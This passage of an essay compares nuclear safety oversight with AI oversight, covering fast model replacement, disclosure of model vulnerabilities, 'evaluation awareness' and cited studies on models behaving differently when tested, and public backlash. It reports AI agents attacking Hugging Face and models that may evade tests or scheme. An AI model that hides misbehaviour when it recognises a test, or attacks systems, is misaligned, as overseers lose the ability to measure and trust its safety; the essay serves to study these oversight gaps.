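Many critics think nuclear technology and AI are too different for the comparison to be useful. A reactor has one main purpose, while people use AI for many purposes, including homework and hacking. An opinion article in the Greek newspaper To Vima says AI systems do not fail the way nuclear reactors do. Hatz replies that a comparison can still be helpful if it shows what won't work or provides more precise terms for a problem. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*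 that history offers lessons but not blueprints. She points out that countries adopted the nuclear controls they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

The lessons about reading reports and obtaining records concern how people handle information, so they depend much less on physics than the lessons about physical failures. The critics are right about physical failures, because knowing how steam affects a reactor won't help anyone understand a language model.

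A more serious difference is that AI models change faster than reactors. A reactor may run for 40 years or more, so engineers can use a report from 1980 to correct a weakness that still exists in 2000. A developer may replace a model within months, before anyone has finished investigating it. As Ansari points out, a model can also become more capable without further training if someone gives it new tools or lets it work for longer. Approving a model once, as a regulator approves a reactor design, would therefore give limited assurance.

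However, replacing a model does not necessarily remove the fault. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on more than one model, and the faulty tests at Irregular affected models from several developers. A lesson about how companies train or test their models can still apply after a model is replaced. Investigators would still need to publish preliminary findings within weeks, as the National Transportation Safety Board did after the Washington Metro crash.

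Publishing a fault can also help attackers. A stranger can do little with the knowledge that a reactor has a weak pipe support, but anyone with internet access might be able to use a trick that bypasses an AI model's safeguards. Software security researchers usually tell the owner privately and publish after the repair. This approach worked reasonably well for the Medicare portal, which was offline before the public heard about the breach.

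Fixing a weakness before publishing its details works less well when the weakness is in the model itself, because the developer may be able to block known tricks without removing the underlying problem. If anyone can download the model, users can also train away its built-in safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. There is a good case for keeping the details of such a weakness confidential for a long time. But a company can withhold the instructions for an attack and still disclose that the weakness exists, how it was found and whether other developers have checked for it.

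### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a faulty relief valve, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness", and it could make a dangerous model look safe.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI models can often tell when they are being tested. The benchmark uses records of tests and of ordinary use to measure how well models recognise tests and which tests are easiest to recognise. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced suspicion of a test in about 9 percent of the records from one evaluation. It also describes work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden aims. The models took fewer covert actions but also became more aware of their situation,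 so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is weaker. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Sheshadri and colleagues tested 25 models for a "compliance gap", a difference in how readily a model obeys depending on whether it thinks its answers are being observed. The gap exceeded 1 percent in only five. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found in 2026 that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they suspected a test. These findings are reassuring about the models studied, but even one model that behaves differently could matter a great deal if millions of people use it.

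A simple calculation shows what testers need to know. Let m be the share of real tasks on which a model misbehaves and a the share of tests it recognises. In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly in every test it recognises and as usual in the rest. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then:

m × (1 − a)

Suppose the true rate is 2 percent. If the model recognises 9 percent of tests, testers will measure about 1.8 percent, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises 90 percent, they will measure 0.2 percent. The 9 percent figure for Claude includes only cases where the model expressed its suspicion, so the true share could be higher. Like the nuclear inspectors who missed violations, testers cannot tell from their results alone how much they have missed.

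Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected official tests, but an AI model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it to. A developer could therefore publish honest test results that are still misleading. The AI equivalent of testing Volkswagen's cars on ordinary roads is to monitor models in real use and compare the results with those from the tests.

*The Evaluation Differential* proposes that auditors limit their conclusions to what the tests can support. For example, they might report that a model behaved safely in tests it showed no sign of recognising as tests, rather than call the model safe. This would make it harder for a regulator to mistake a good test score for proof of safety, though it would not find a hidden fault.

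A model can also mistake the real world for a test, as Gemini apparently did before it identified its targets as real. Making tests more realistic so that models cannot recognise them could make this mistake more likely. Developers would then need reliable barriers between the tests and the internet, which several lacked in 2026.

### Would public alarm improve detection?

Many people fear that an AI accident would provoke a backlash like the one against nuclear power. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, cites an analysis that associated Three Mile Island with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. It warns against letting "speculative fears" lead to heavy-handed rules. The costly reactor changes of the 1970s, whose safety benefits were often unknown, give this concern some support. Public alarm can also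 be badly informed. In a poll after Three Mile Island, 36 percent of respondents believed the accident would produce a mushroom cloud.

But rising costs and stricter rules had begun to slow American reactor construction before 1979, so the 72 percent figure does not show that public alarm caused the whole decline. CNAS also does not argue for leaving AI companies alone. It calls a reported plan to dismantle the US government's AI Safety Institute a "self-inflicted wound" because it considers preventing a disaster the best way to avoid a backlash.

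Barkett and colleagues want much stronger oversight but doubt that more rules would be enough. They think a company can complete every required safety procedure and still drift towards an accident. The same could happen under a law that required many more tests of AI models, if the models recognised the tests or nobody read the results. Spending on analysts and access to records would be more likely to reveal something new.

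The opposing worry is that AI gets too little scrutiny. Licensing, compulsory event reports, outside advisers and public hearings did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, and frontier AI has fewer of these safeguards. Barkett and colleagues add that investigators could at least work out what had gone wrong in the disasters they studied. A large AI failure might be harder to understand or impossible to recover from, so society might not be able to learn from it as the nuclear industry did.

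To its credit, the AI industry discusses its own dangers more openly than NASA, the NRC or Boeing did at a similar stage. Several leading developers have large safety teams and publish research on how their models could go wrong. That openness helps outsiders understand the general risks, but they need much more specific information to find a fault. The NRC misunderstood the importance of the Davis-Besse incident, but it had a report on it for more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident. By contrast, nothing published so far suggests that any regulator had a report of the agents' messages at OpenAI before the agents attacked Hugging Face.
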